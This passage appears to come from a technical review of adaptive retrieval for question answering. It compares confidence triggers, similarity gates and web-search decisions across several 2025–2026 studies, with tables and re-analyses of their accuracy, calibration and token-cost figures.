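Thresholds tuned on few examples overfit. In tests of Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages, policies tuned on 120 questions were more accurate on those questions than on new ones, by 2.6 points with one threshold and 3.4 points with two. With 960 tuning questions, the differences were 0.5 and 0.9 points.

ExDR tunes three thresholds on 517 posts. Overfitting doesn't inflate its published accuracies, which come from separate test posts, but it may have made the thresholds worse than those of a simpler rule.

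Dong and colleagues also simulated a designer who labels 400 questions and then picks the fastest policy whose accuracy is within one point of the best fixed policy. In the hardest setting, where several policies were nearly tied, 56% of these choices lost more than a point on the remaining questions. A rule that allowed for sampling error cut this to 10%.

### Stated confidence on commercial models

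*Beyond Self-Knowledge* extends the comparison to models that don't reveal token probabilities. In July 2026, its researchers put 3,000 questions from six collections to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered each question and rated its confidence from 0 to 1. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved up to five passages and asked the model again.

The thresholds, tuned on separate questions, were 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini and 0.9 for Claude. At the threshold of 1.0, the system retrieved for 98.5% of GPT-5.5's questions but only 62.8% of Gemini's, so retrieval rates at the same threshold can differ widely between models.

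The control retrieved for the same number of questions in each combination of model and collection, but chose them at random. F1 here measures the overlap in words between an answer and the reference answer:

| Policy | Mean F1 | Passages per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 |
| Random questions | 0.459 | 3.93 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 |
| Confidence trigger | 0.483 | 3.95 |
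| Perfect choice | 0.523 | 3.97 |

The trigger beat random selection in 17 of the 18 combinations. But the 2.4-point average gain overstates the value of selection, because the control reuses answers from the "never" and "always" runs, while the trigger generates new ones by a different procedure. On 2WikiMultiHopQA with GPT-5.5, the system scored 1.5 points above always retrieving, even though it also retrieved for every question. On Natural Questions, it retrieved for 98.8% and led by 3.4 points.

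The Gemini results give a cleaner estimate of the benefit of choosing questions by confidence. In a separate analysis, the researchers kept the existing answers and changed only which questions used retrieval. Choosing by confidence gave an F1 of 0.500, with retrieval used for 62.6% of the questions. The published results imply an F1 of about 0.484 for random selection at nearly the same rates. The 0.500 excludes questions without a usable confidence figure, which probably raises it by about half a point. Choosing by confidence rather than at random therefore added roughly one F1 point.

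The evidence for the trigger's lead over always retrieving is weaker. Only three of the 18 differences were statistically significant, and one of those favored always retrieving. The trigger also used 28.2% more tokens, because the extra first answers used more tokens than skipping passages saved.

If a trigger beats both always retrieving and never retrieving, the trial can rule out random selection without a separate control, because the expected accuracy of randomly mixing the two lies between their accuracies. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026) report such a result in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* for Llama-2-7b, a much older model, on Natural Questions. Their two triggers beat always retrieving by 2.1 and 3.3 points, and never retrieving by 4.7 and 5.9 points. The results are preliminary, and Dey et al. don't report how they set the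 thresholds.

### Judging the evidence after the search

Some signals, such as the similarity score that the search system gives each passage, are available only after the search. In the four Wikipedia settings of *Know Before You Fetch*, these scores separated first-passage rescues from harms with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76, about as well as the model's confidence (0.68 to 0.74). On the Natural Questions and MS MARCO pools, they also gave some indication of whether to read more, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.61, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 for confidence.

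This suggests that a system could save time by searching for every question and using the similarity score to decide whether the model reads the passage, without generating a first answer. In the timings by Dong and colleagues, searching for one passage took 18 milliseconds, while the models took 107 to 645 milliseconds to answer from memory. Dong and colleagues didn't test this policy, and it would make less sense where searches are slow or cost money.

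*MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a similarity gate on a two-label task. Given a medical question and a passage, the model classifies an answer as correct or as containing a fabricated detail, often a single changed word. A strong model had a macro-F1 of 91% with the correct passage but about 35% with a wrong one, which is lower than its score with no passage.

The gate measures how many distinctive words the question and passage share, and declines to answer if the overlap is too low. In a test where half the passages were wrong, it raised macro-F1 from 61.0 to 74.2 on the cases the system still answered. About 99% of those cases had the correct passage, so the gate must have declined about half of all cases or more.

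The test was easier than a real search. The deliberately chosen wrong passages had an average similarity to the question of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the correct ones. A search engine that ranks by similarity would rarely return such passages. Its mistakes look more like those in the Wikipedia tests by Pavlíček and colleagues, where passages were on the right subject but didn't settle the claim. A similarity gate would probably let many of those through.

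### Using retrieved examples only when they are decisive

Tang and Zhao (2026), in *T-DuMpRa*, apply a stricter rule to a classifier of skin-lesion photographs. It isn't a language model, but like ExDR it has fixed labels and retrieves from labelled training data. Each class has several prototypes, which are averages of similar training images. The system always compares a new image with the prototypes, and lets them influence the result only if all of these conditions hold:

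- The classifier's highest label probability is below a threshold.
- The prototypes favor one label strongly and by a clear margin.
- The prototypes and the classifier favor different labels, and their probabilities differ substantially overall.

A confidence trigger like ExDR's checks only the first of these. The other conditions address the chance that retrieval will actually correct the label.

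On HAM10000, a set of images with seven types of lesion, this rule reached 90.2% accuracy. Blending in the prototypes for every image gave 89.7%, and the same training without prototypes gave 89.5%. The gains are small partly because, with the default settings, the classifier keeps 90% of the weight even when the rule fires. The prototypes can therefore change a label only if the classifier's probabilities for the two labels are within about 0.11 of each other.

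### Signals that failed when tested alone

Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, combined confidence and evidence signals in one score. The system reads five passages and answers. If the score is below 0.6, it adds five more passages and tries again, for up to three rounds. Certainty is the average token probability or, for models that hide it, agreement among three samples. Kamthan then measured how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones:

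| Model, questions | Certainty | Answer–passage similarity | Spread of passage scores | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 0.607 | 0.517 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 0.651 | 0.568 | 0.550 | 0.644 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 0.769 | 0.353 | 0.572 | 0.682 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 0.776 | 0.374 | 0.594 | 0.733 |

The combined score did worse than certainty alone in all four rows. Adding weak signals can make a trigger worse, and this could also happen with ExDR's three-signal rule.

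Kamthan attributes the failure of answer–passage similarity to the difference in length between a two-word answer and a long passage. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one of 0.353, which means that wrong answers were usually more similar to the passages than right ones. The cause may be exact matching, which counted "Wichita, Kansas" as wrong because the reference was "Wichita", since longer answers may also resemble the passage more. If so, exact matching also makes certainty look better than it is, because longer answers are more likely to vary between samples.

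The spread of passage scores was also misleading. Kamthan first treated a wide spread as a bad sign, which gave an AUROC of 0.427 for Claude on HotpotQA, and then reversed the signal to get 0.573. The reversed signal was still worse than chance for Qwen.

The trial has no equal-budget control, but the published results at different thresholds allow an estimate. On TriviaQA, Claude's accuracy was 35.5% with one round for every question and 40.0% with an average of 2.88 rounds. Randomly assigning questions to these two settings would give about 37.4% accuracy at an average of 1.81 rounds. The trigger reached 40.0% at the same average, a gain of about five correct answers in 200 questions. On HotpotQA, the same estimate shows no gain (33.2% for random assignment, 33.0% for the trigger). Qwen almost never retrieved more passages, and its accuracy didn't change.

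### Models that decide when to search the web

Commercial models with built-in web search decide internally whether to retrieve evidence. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested this decision on 783 questions about facts that predate the models' training cutoffs. With search on, each model could search up to twice but didn't have to.

The published counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 can be used to compare the model's choices of when to search with random ones. The model searched on 681 questions. Searching corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 right answers wrong, a net gain of 262. Without search, the model had been right on about 81 of the other 102 questions, so searching on those too could have gained at most 21 more. Searching on 681 questions chosen at random would have gained at most 246 on average. The model's own choices gained at least 16 more correct answers than that, or 2 percentage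 points, although it skipped only 13% of the searches.

Kale also reports that confidence became less well calibrated with search on, and attributes this to overconfidence. The last column below gives the largest ECE that overconfidence alone could produce. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, and confidence can't exceed 1:

| Model | Accuracy, search off → on | ECE, search off → on | Limit with search on |
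|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% → 84.6% | 0.10 → 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% → 74.7% | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% → 90.7% | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% → 86.8% | 0.08 → 0.21 | 0.13 |

The reported errors are above the limit, clearly for three of the models. Either the models gave too little confidence to many right answers, or the published figures contain a mistake. Calibration may well have worsened, but overconfidence can't fully explain the errors. The finding matters most for deciding whether to search again, because the models stated this confidence after they had the chance to search.

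Another 288 questions were about facts that had changed since training, so the models needed to search every time. They searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions, but only 60.8% to 71.4% of their answers were right. When a separate program always searched Google and gave the same models a summary of the top two results, accuracy was 85.3% to 90.9%. GPT-5-mini gained 19.4 points this way, but it had originally failed to search for only 12.5% of the questions, so perfect decisions about when to search could not have closed the whole gap. Annotators traced most of the failures after a search to poor queries or poor sources, and relatively few to a model misreading good evidence.
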